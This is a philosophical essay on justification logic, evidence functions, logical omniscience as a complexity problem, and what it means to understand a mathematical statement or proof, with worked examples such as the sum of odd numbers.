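Suppose that x is a proof of p and y is a proof of p → q. The term for q comes from the axiom for application:

1. With y for s and x for t, the axiom is y:(p → q) → (x:p → (y·x):q).
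2. Since y:(p → q) and x:p are both true, (y·x):q follows.

If z is a proof of q → r, the same steps give (z·(y·x)):r. The term z·(y·x) records both inferences and their order, which the dynamic logics represented as successive changes to a model.

Such a record matters when someone has a good and a bad reason for the same belief. In an example due to Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke, you drive through an area full of papier-mâché barns and happen to look at a real one, which is red. None of the fakes is red. You cannot know that it is a barn just from its shape, but you do know that it is a red barn. By the distribution axiom for K, you then know that it is a barn, which seems to contradict the first judgement. Let b be "that is a barn" and d "that is red". Justification logic separates your two reasons for b:

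- u:b, where u is the object's barn-like shape;
- (a·v):b, where v is your reason for b ∧ d and a is a proof of (b ∧ d) → b.

You know b because of a·v and not because of u, so there is no contradiction. We have to learn from the story that u is a bad reason, because the formulas do not show it.

Terms also distinguish equivalent statements. Fermat's Last Theorem and 0 = 0 are both provable and therefore equivalent, but a proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If v proves φ and u proves φ ↔ ψ, one can build a proof of ψ from u and v, but it is a different proof from v. First-order versions of LP, the subject of *On Semantics of First-Order Justification Logic with Binding Modalities* (2025), also distinguish proving a formula that contains a variable from proving it for a particular value of the variable.

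Protopopescu adds the verification operator V to LP, which lets us write out the argument for co-reflection that Artemov and Protopopescu gave in words. They said that checking a proof of p yields a proof of Kp. In classical terms the principle was □p → □V□p, and one way to fill in the terms is

x:p → (c·!!x):V(x:p)

If x proves p, then !x proves x:p, and !!x proves !x:(x:p). The constant c proves the axiom that whatever !x proves is verified, so applying c to !!x gives a proof that someone has verified x:p. The formula has a term for this proof but none for the verification itself, because the operator V has no term. Protopopescu leaves terms for verifications to future work.

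### Evidence functions and awareness sets

Fitting (2005), in *The logic of proofs, semantically*, gave LP a semantics based on possible worlds. A Fitting model adds an evidence function 𝓔, which Alexey Mkrtychev had introduced in 1997, to a standard model. For each world w and term t, 𝓔(w, t) is the set of formulas for which t is admissible evidence at w. As in a court, evidence can be admissible without being conclusive. The clause for justification is:

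t:φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world w′ such that wRw′, and φ is in 𝓔(w, t).

The first condition is the clause for implicit knowledge, Lφ. To see what the second does, choose one term t and treat 𝓔(w, t) as the agent's awareness set at w. If Aₜφ means that φ is in this set, the clause makes the following formula valid:

t:φ ↔ Lφ ∧ Aₜφ

This is Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge, with t:φ in place of Xφ. A variable x can therefore justify p ∧ q without justifying q ∧ p, just as an agent can be aware of p ∧ q without being aware of q ∧ p.

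The difference is that a Fitting model has a separate set for every term, and these sets must respect the operations:

- If φ → ψ is in 𝓔(w, s) and φ is in 𝓔(w, t), then ψ is in 𝓔(w, s·t).
- Every formula in 𝓔(w, s) or 𝓔(w, t) is also in 𝓔(w, s + t).
- If φ is in 𝓔(w, t), then t:φ is in 𝓔(w, !t).
- If c is a constant for an axiom, that axiom is in 𝓔(w, c) at every world w.

In models of LP, accessibility is also reflexive and transitive, and evidence admissible at a world remains admissible at every world accessible from it.

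In the one-world awareness structure where p and q are true and the awareness set is {p, p → q}, the agent explicitly knew both premises but not q. Suppose we try to copy this in a Fitting model by letting x be evidence only for p, and y only for p → q. Neither x nor y justifies q. But the first condition puts q in 𝓔(w, y·x), and q is true at w, so (y·x):q is true. We cannot remove q from that set as we could from an awareness set.

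The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as an advantage, because awareness sets can behave strangely. An agent may explicitly know p ∧ q while being unaware of p, whereas an agent with a reason x for p ∧ q always has the reason c·x for p. This difference is an advantage only if we want to describe which conclusions the agent's reasons support. Fagin and Halpern also wanted to describe people who have not yet drawn those conclusions.

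Fitting's clause also shares a weakness with theirs, because it does not require t itself to rule out the alternatives to φ. Student b in the geometry exam implicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees but cannot derive it. Suppose the wording of the question, x, suggests 30 degrees. If the model counts x as admissible evidence for this answer, then x justifies it, even though the other answers are ruled out by information that she has not put together.

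Konolige's complaint that the possible worlds in an awareness structure are unnecessary has a counterpart here. Mkrtychev's models have only one world, yet the same formulas of LP are valid in them as in Fitting's models. An evidence function is therefore enough to characterize the valid formulas of LP, without an accessibility relation.

Sedlár connects the two traditions more closely. *Justifications, awareness and epistemic dynamics* (2013) gives LP a class of models that are a special case of Fagin and Halpern's models of general awareness, with justification terms in the role of agents. *Relating Logics of Justifications and Evidence* (2014) gives each term t its own awareness set and its own accessibility relation, which connects each world to the worlds compatible with the evidence t. In these models, t:φ requires φ to be in t's awareness set and true at every world compatible with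 t. A world compatible with s·t must be compatible with both s and t.

This removes the difficulty about the exam. The wording of the question is compatible with worlds where the angle is not 30 degrees, so it no longer justifies the answer, whatever else the student's information rules out. But the new condition is very demanding. In Sedlár's example, Alice sees a table in front of her. Her experience supports the statement that there is a table there but does not guarantee it, because she could have the same experience while hallucinating. Her experience does "guarantee" every tautology, since tautologies are true at all worlds, but it supports none of them. It therefore strictly justifies neither the statement about the table nor any tautology. Sedlár keeps a separate operator for each kind of support, so the logic can still express the ordinary sense in which Alice has evidence that there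 is a table.

### Recovering a proof from a claim to know

Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, object that awareness sets and similar filters are all or nothing. An adult can learn how never to lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows such a strategy for chess, although that strategy also depends only on the rules. An awareness set can include the first strategy and leave out the second, but this does not explain why the second is so much harder to find.

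*Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (2009) proposes to measure the difficulty of proving what is known. It considers the theorems of a logic that mean "φ is known", such as Kφ or t:φ. The logic passes the strong test, and so is not omniscient, if an algorithm can take any such theorem and construct a proof of φ in polynomial time, meaning time that does not exceed some fixed power of the theorem's length. The weak test requires only that φ have a proof whose length is polynomial in the length of the theorem.

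They measure effort against the length of the claim to know φ rather than the length of φ, because stating Fermat's Last Theorem did not help anyone prove it. By contrast, the computer program Coq produced a long proof term for the four colour theorem, which another computer can use to recover and check the proof.

Standard epistemic logics almost certainly fail both tests:

1. Kφ is only one symbol longer than φ, and it is a theorem whenever φ is.
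2. If the logic passed the weak test, every theorem φ would have a proof of length polynomial in the length of φ. This includes every classical tautology.
3. Tautologies would then always have short proofs that a computer could check quickly, which would imply NP = co-NP.
4. If the logic passed the strong test, an algorithm could also find these proofs quickly, which would imply P = NP.

Most computer scientists expect both equations to be false, though nobody has proved it. A similar argument applies to IEL, where Kφ is also a theorem exactly when φ is. IEL's decision problem is PSPACE-complete, so IEL could pass the weak test only if every problem in PSPACE were in NP.

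The logic of general awareness passes the test trivially. Its awareness sets can be empty, so no formula Xφ is a theorem and there is nothing to test. Artemov and Kuznets want agents who can reason, so they also look for a way to express knowledge of every theorem.

To see how much information such a claim must contain, take the theorem p → p. Let a be a constant for all axioms of the form φ → (ψ → φ), and b a constant for all axioms of the form (φ → (ψ → χ)) → ((φ → ψ) → (φ → χ)). The proof and its terms are:

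1. a justifies p → ((p → p) → p).
2. b justifies (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)).
3. By application, b·a justifies (p → (p → p)) → (p → p).
4. a justifies p → (p → p).
5. By application, (b·a)·a justifies p → p.

Artemov and Kuznets compare several languages that reveal more and more of a proof like this one. In the table, the subscript in K₅ gives the number of steps, and each dot • stands for an unnamed axiom.

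| Claim to know p → p | What it reveals about the proof | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K(p → p) | nothing | fails both tests unless NP = co-NP |
| ⟨F⟩X(p → p), in Duc's logic | some course of thought leads to it | fails both tests unless NP = co-NP |
| K₅(p → p) | five steps are enough | passes the weak test if we count only the lines of a proof |
| [(• · •) · •](p → p) | how the steps fit together | passes the weak test |
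| ((b·a)·a):(p → p) | which axioms it uses as well | passes both tests |

The last row assumes that terms contain no sums and that each constant stands for only one form of axiom. A sum s + t does not show whether s or t justifies the formula, so an algorithm might have to try both. A constant that covered infinitely many unrelated axioms could hide an unlimited amount of information. The 2009 paper also allows sums, provided the claim lists the axioms its constants stand for.

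These results hold for a suitable choice of proof system, which can be very simple. Since a computer can quickly check whether a formula t:φ of the right kind is a theorem, Artemov and Kuznets can count the formula itself as a proof of φ. The tests cover only theorems, so they do not apply to Zoe's knowledge about her hen, because that knowledge depends on premises. Artemov and Kuznets leave such knowledge to future work.

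### Terms that nobody has

Terms can grow without limit. *Analytic Methods for the Logic of Proofs* assigns size 1 to each constant or variable, and assigns s·t the size of s plus the size of t plus 1. Suppose x is a proof of p₀ and each of the billion conditionals leading from p₀ to q has its own variable. Each application adds 2 to the term's size, so the term for q has size 2,000,000,001. Reading it at one symbol per second would take more than 63 years, yet the logic treats it like any other term. The tests do not exclude such terms either, because an algorithm can count as fast even if it takes a long time to process a long claim.

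*A logic of explicit knowledge* treats this growth as useful. Reasons become more complex as consequences get further from what the agent started with, so their size roughly measures the resources needed. An agent could then be said to know only what it can justify with a term within a size limit. With a limit of 3, someone with the proofs x, y and z would know q by the term y·x, but not r, whose term z·(y·x) has size 5. The measure is imperfect, because a written proof can refer back to an earlier line many times, whereas the term has to repeat that line's whole justification each time.

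A limit on the size of proofs would not explain Mersenne's ignorance, because Cole's factorization gives a proof that fits on a page that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite. If terms stand for all the proofs that Peano arithmetic allows, a fairly short term t justified this statement in 1644, and Mersenne's difficulty was finding it. Artemov and Kuznets acknowledge that passing their tests does not guarantee a feasible way to get from φ to a term for φ.

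The same problem arises for every theorem. If each axiom has a constant, then every theorem φ has a term t for which t:φ is also a theorem. Logicians call this property internalization. In the proof of p → p, for example, constants justify the axioms, and application justifies the result of each use of modus ponens. We can weaken the agent by giving constants to only some of the axioms, or to none, but an agent with reasons for p and p → q still has a reason for q by application.

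So "some term justifies φ" is as omniscient as Hintikka's K. Fitting describes models in which Lφ is true exactly when some term justifies φ, and LP is complete for these models if every axiom has a constant. Justification logic avoids omniscience only about a particular t, since a proof of one theorem is usually not a proof of another. To describe what Mersenne knew, we would also have to specify which terms he had.

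Justification logics generally do not specify which proof the agent has. Sedlár points out that they have no notion of a justification's being available to the agent, and suggests that one could count t as available at w if 𝓔(w, t) is not empty. But if x is evidence for p and y is evidence for p → q, then q is in 𝓔(w, y·x), so y·x is available too. The agent would therefore have every reason it could build from the reasons it had. An awareness set for proofs, listing the terms the agent has constructed, would avoid this because it need not be closed under application.

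An agent who had a term might still not understand it. The encyclopedia describes models with several agents in which everyone is assumed to understand every term. Yet Artemov and Kuznets think a human could probably neither recover nor check the proof of the four colour theorem from Coq's term. Someone could store that term on a computer and correctly believe that it proves the theorem without being able to follow any of its steps.

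## Is awareness of a statement, with a proof of it, enough for understanding?

Someone who has Coq's proof term for the four colour theorem is aware of the theorem and has a proof of it. She may understand the statement without understanding the proof or why four colours are always enough. People use "understand" for all three, though each requires something different.

### Understanding a statement

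If awareness of a statement means having its concepts, then awareness looks like a good account of understanding the statement. Iggy does not understand remarks about kangaroos because he has no concept of a kangaroo. But this leaves open what it means to have a concept, especially in mathematics, where we cannot point at the objects.

Dummett held that to understand a sentence is to be able to recognise what would count as evidence for or against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* connects this with the idea, which Dummett took from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a word is its use. In mathematics the evidence is a proof. *Feasible constructivism* (2026) quotes the central argument from a 1975 paper, which is that we learn mathematical language by being trained to recognise when a statement holds, and such training cannot give us an idea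 of truth that goes beyond our means of recognising it.

On this view, you understand Goldbach's conjecture if you could recognise a proof of it or a counterexample. You don't also need to grasp how all of the infinitely many even numbers above 2 could happen to be sums of two primes without there being a proof. Fagin and Halpern assume this is possible, since the conjecture is true or false at every world in their models.

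Recognising a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Mersenne could not find the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, but he could have multiplied Cole's two numbers. By Dummett's standard, he therefore understood the statement that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite. If we read Aφ as "the agent could recognise a proof of φ", Mersenne was aware of that statement, and Fagin and Halpern's definition again wrongly implies that he explicitly knew it.

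Dummett's standard can seem too demanding. A twelve-year-old can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, and can check a proposed counterexample by arithmetic, but would not recognise Wiles's proof as a proof. One could reply that she would recognise it after enough training, or if somebody broke it into small enough steps. But Dummett wrote of constructions we are "capable of effecting", and *Feasible constructivism* argues that taking this phrase seriously leads to a view stricter than intuitionism. Intuitionists accept the proof that uses a billion conditionals, although reading it would take decades.

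Conditionals raise another difficulty. A proof of φ → ψ has to be a method that works on every proof of φ, and nobody can recognise such a method by testing it on infinitely many proofs. In *Verifiers and Generators*, Barenbaum (2026) gives a formal answer. The meaning of each formula is a program, its verifier, which accepts a piece of data if it is evidence for the formula and otherwise rejects it or never gives an answer. Each formula also has a generator, which produces a generic piece of evidence for it. The verifier for φ → ψ then needs only one test, in which it applies the proposed method to the generic evidence for φ and passes the result to the verifier for ψ.

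Take p → (q → p), and a program that accepts two inputs and returns the first:

1. The verifier gives the program generic evidence for p, and then generic evidence for q.
2. The program returns the generic evidence for p.
3. The verifier for p accepts this, so the program is evidence for p → (q → p).

No ordinary program passes the corresponding test for p → q, because it would have to turn generic evidence for p into something that the verifier for q accepts. Barenbaum proves for three intuitionistic systems that a formula is a theorem exactly when some program passes its test. The program must be able to finish its computation. It also must not contain generators, because every verifier accepts the output of its own generator. The difficult part is showing that a method that works on generic evidence also works on real evidence.

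This answers the worry about conditionals and gives some support to the condition that atoms generate awareness. Once we have verifiers and generators for the atoms, the definitions supply them for every formula built from those atoms. But the theory leaves the atoms unanalysed, as awareness structures do. It explains how someone who understands "it is raining" and "the road is wet" can understand "if it is raining, the road is wet", but another theory would have to explain how they understand the two simpler sentences.

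### Checking a proof and seeing its plan

Running a verifier checks a proof, and mathematicians distinguish checking a proof from understanding it. Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know not only that each step is correct but also why the steps come in this order. Until they do, he wrote, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". According to *Beyond World Models* (2025), many mathematicians can easily check a famous proof that Don Zagier published in 1990 but struggle to understand it.

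Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 with a very long computer calculation, and their proof was controversial. The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy came from a desire for a proof that people could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) draws the same distinction between certifying a conclusion and explaining why it holds, and warns that certified proofs may become abundant while human understanding lags behind.

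Thurston's remark comes from a discussion in *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026), which says that a person who understands a proof has a set of abilities that the checker lacks. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand a subject will probably describe the problems the student can solve. In 2008 Avigad listed eleven abilities that we associate with understanding a proof, including outlining it, picking out the key steps, saying where it uses each assumption, generalising it and relating it to a diagram. Avigad thinks a theory of understanding should describe such abilities and can leave it to other sciences to explain how brains or computers produce them.

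Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, describe how someone comes to understand a proof. A proof normally has a plan behind it, which they represent as a tree. The root is the intention to prove the theorem. It branches into more specific intentions, and these branch again until each one calls for a single inference. To understand the proof, a reader has to reconstruct this tree and reproduce the reasoning that led from each intention to the ones below it.

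Their main example is James McKay's 1959 proof of a theorem about groups. A group is a collection of elements with a multiplication that one can always undo, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The theorem is that if a prime p divides the number of elements in a finite group, then the number of elements x with xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. McKay takes all sequences of p elements whose product is 1 and counts them in two ways. A reader can check both counts and still wonder why anyone would think of those sequences.

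McKay's introduction gives the reason by starting with p = 2. Each row of a group's multiplication table contains 1 exactly once, so if the group has an even number of elements, the table has an even number of 1s. The 1s off the diagonal come in pairs, because ab = 1 implies ba = 1. That leaves an even number on the diagonal, one for each element x with x² = 1. The sequences in the general proof generalize the positions of the 1s from products of two elements to products of p elements. After reading this, a reader could have thought of the proof, or can at least see how somebody might.

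Hamami and Morris regard their account as compatible with Avigad's, since reconstructing a plan requires abilities and also gives the reader some. They measure a person's understanding by how much of the plan the person has reconstructed. But they separate several of Avigad's abilities from understanding a proof. They suggest that generalising a proof belongs with checking it, and that drawing diagrams or giving examples belongs with general mathematical skill.

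A justification term also has the structure of a tree, but it records only the inferences, leaving out the prover's aim at each stage and the reasons for choosing this route. Hamami and Morris count grasping the logical relations among the statements in a proof as checking the proof, not understanding it.

### Adding up odd numbers

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². One can prove this by induction, a standard method for statements about all positive whole numbers:

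1. The statement is true for n = 1, because 1 = 1².
2. Suppose it is true for n = k, so that the first k odd numbers add up to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, and k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². So the statement is also true for n = k + 1.
3. It is therefore true for every n.

One can also prove it with a picture. Start with a single dot in the bottom left corner and keep adding L-shaped borders along the top and right. Here each numeral stands for a dot, and shows which border the dot belongs to:

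```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

There is one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Each border has two more dots than the one before, because it is one dot longer in each direction, and each border completes a larger square.

The induction is easy to understand by Hamami and Morris's standard, because its plan is the usual one for such theorems and the rest is simple algebra. But a reader who has reconstructed the whole plan may find it a strange coincidence that odd numbers add up to squares. The picture removes that impression by showing that the odd numbers are the differences between successive squares. Understanding a proof is therefore not quite the same as understanding why its conclusion is true, although Hamami and Morris note that the first usually leads to the second.

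The induction also requires us to know the answer, n², before we start, whereas someone playing with dots could discover it. If they started with two dots side by side instead, the borders would have 4, 6 and 8 dots, and each would complete a rectangle one dot wider than it is tall, so the first n even numbers add up to n(n + 1).

The difference is easy to exaggerate, however. The picture shows only the first four odd numbers. To be sure that the pattern continues, we have to see that a border around a square of side k always has k + k + 1 dots, which is the algebra in the second step of the induction. A reader who sees a border in the equation k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)² gets as much from the induction as from the picture. If we wrote out both proofs in Peano arithmetic, they might well have the same justification term. The picture seems to add less to the proof than to what a reader can do with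 it, which favours Avigad's account.

Other pairs of proofs differ more deeply. The numbers 5 and 13 are each the sum of two squares, and so is their product, since 65 = 8² + 1². Avigad gives two proofs that this holds for any two such numbers. One multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and rearranges the result, which proves the claim but leaves it mysterious why it is true. The other uses complex numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Each has a "norm", a² + b², so every sum of two squares is a norm. The product of two norms is the norm of the product, so it is also a sum of two squares. These proofs would have different terms, but nothing in the terms would mark one proof as more illuminating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* lists, among the questions that philosophers had neglected, why mathematicians prove the same theorem several times,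 when one proof would be enough if the only purpose were to establish its truth.

### Knowing why

*A Logic of Knowing Why* (Xu, Wang and Studer 2016) adds an operator Ky to epistemic logic, where Kyφ means that the agent knows why φ is true. K keeps its classical reading, with the S5 principles. You know why a window is broken only if there is a particular explanation that you know to be the right one. Knowing that some explanation exists is not enough.

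Their models add a set of explanations, and specify which explanations explain which formulas at each world. The main clause is:

Kyφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w and a single explanation t explains φ at all of them.

Suppose you see a broken window and cannot tell whether a stone or a storm broke it. You consider two worlds possible, one for each explanation. The window is broken in both, so you know that it is broken, but you do not know why. If you then learn that there was no storm, only the world with the stone remains, and you know why. *Dynamic extensions for the logic of knowing why with public announcements* (2017) adds announcements to the logic, and an announcement can change what you know in this way.

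The models resemble Fitting's models for justification logic, but explanations are not justifications. The length of a flagpole's shadow can justify a belief about the pole's height without explaining why the pole is that tall. Xu and colleagues also leave out the sum operation, under which s + t would explain whatever either s or t explains. With it, "a stone or a storm" would explain the broken window at both worlds, and you would know why the window broke without knowing which had happened.

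An agent who knows why φ → ψ and knows why φ also knows why ψ, because the two explanations combine. But one familiar principle for K fails for Ky:

- Kφ ∧ Kψ → K(φ ∧ ψ) is valid.
- Kyφ ∧ Kyψ → Ky(φ ∧ ψ) is not valid in general.

A model with one world, where p and q are both true, gives a counterexample. Suppose s explains p, t explains q, and nothing explains any other formula. The agent then knows p ∧ q, knows why p and knows why q, but does not know why p ∧ q. Xu and colleagues compare this with physics, where quantum mechanics and general relativity each explain a great deal, but their conjunction is not a theory of everything.

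This is convincing if "why p ∧ q?" asks why both things happened together. You may know why your train was late and why your umbrella broke without knowing why both happened on the same morning, and there may be no explanation for that. It is less convincing if the question only asks for an explanation of each. The logic also allows for this reading. It has a set of self-evident tautologies, which every agent knows the reason for, and we can choose what the set contains. If it contains every formula φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)), the failed principle becomes valid. An agent can know a tautology outside this set without knowing why it is true.

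The formula Kp ∧ ¬Kyp can describe someone who accepts Fermat's Last Theorem on authority, and we can add in the logic that this person knows that Wiles knows why it is true. But the clause has an awkward consequence for mathematics. Presumably, whatever explains a theorem explains it at every possible world. Then everyone in these models knows why the theorem is true, for the same reason that everyone in Hintikka's models knows that it is true. To avoid this, one has to include worlds where the theorem has a different explanation. Xu and colleagues also offer a better kind of model for this, in which each agent has its own set of explanations, so Wiles can have an explanation that other people lack. The same axioms are sound and complete for these models.

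They deliberately leave open what an explanation is. If the set of explanations includes both proofs that the first n odd numbers add up to a square, then anyone who has checked the induction knows why the theorem is true. Somebody who thinks that only the picture explains it can leave the induction out. The logic describes how explanations combine, but we first have to choose which proofs count as explanations.

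### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

Someone can have any of the things that these logics describe without understanding why a theorem is true.

| What the agent has | What it represents | Who may have it without understanding why |
|---|---|---|
| A formula in its awareness set | on one reading, that the agent has the concepts in the statement | someone who knows what a theorem says but has seen no proof |
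| A verification | that the statement has a proof | someone who relies on experts |
| A justification term | which axioms and inferences lead to the statement | someone who has Coq's term but cannot follow it |
| An explanation, in the logic of knowing why | what makes the statement true | someone who has memorised the explanation from a textbook |

Suppose one student has memorised the picture of the dots and its explanation, and another can also use them to add up the even numbers. The table doesn't distinguish the two students until somebody asks about even numbers. The algorithms of Halpern, Moses and Vardi come closer to capturing this difference, because two agents with the same data can have different algorithms. But these algorithms only answer "Yes", "No" or "?", while the abilities Avigad describes include outlining an argument and saying which steps are important.

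Some philosophers would say that the first student simply knows less. Hamami and Morris cite Christoph Kelp, for whom the fullest understanding of something is "fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge" of it. Knowledge is well connected if a person's beliefs rest on one another as the facts explain and support one another. A student who believes both the theorem and its explanation because they are in the textbook does not meet this condition, since her belief in the theorem rests on the book and not on the explanation. Justification terms suit this view quite well because they show which beliefs rest on which, though one would still have to add which facts explain which.

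Avigad thinks mathematical understanding goes beyond knowledge. In his view, knowledge at any moment is a fixed network of definitions, theorems and proofs, and understanding enables people to use and extend that network. Two students might have equally well-connected beliefs about odd numbers, yet only one might think of starting with a rectangle. Kelp could answer that this student has more comprehensive knowledge, but it is hard to say what further fact she knew before she tried the rectangle.

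The dispute depends partly on what counts as knowledge. Avigad relates the emphasis on abilities to Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. If knowing how is a kind of knowledge, then perhaps understanding is too. But understanding would not be the kind of knowledge that K, X or t:φ expresses. Each of these applies to a statement, and knowing how to use a proof on a new problem does not seem to be knowledge of any particular statement.
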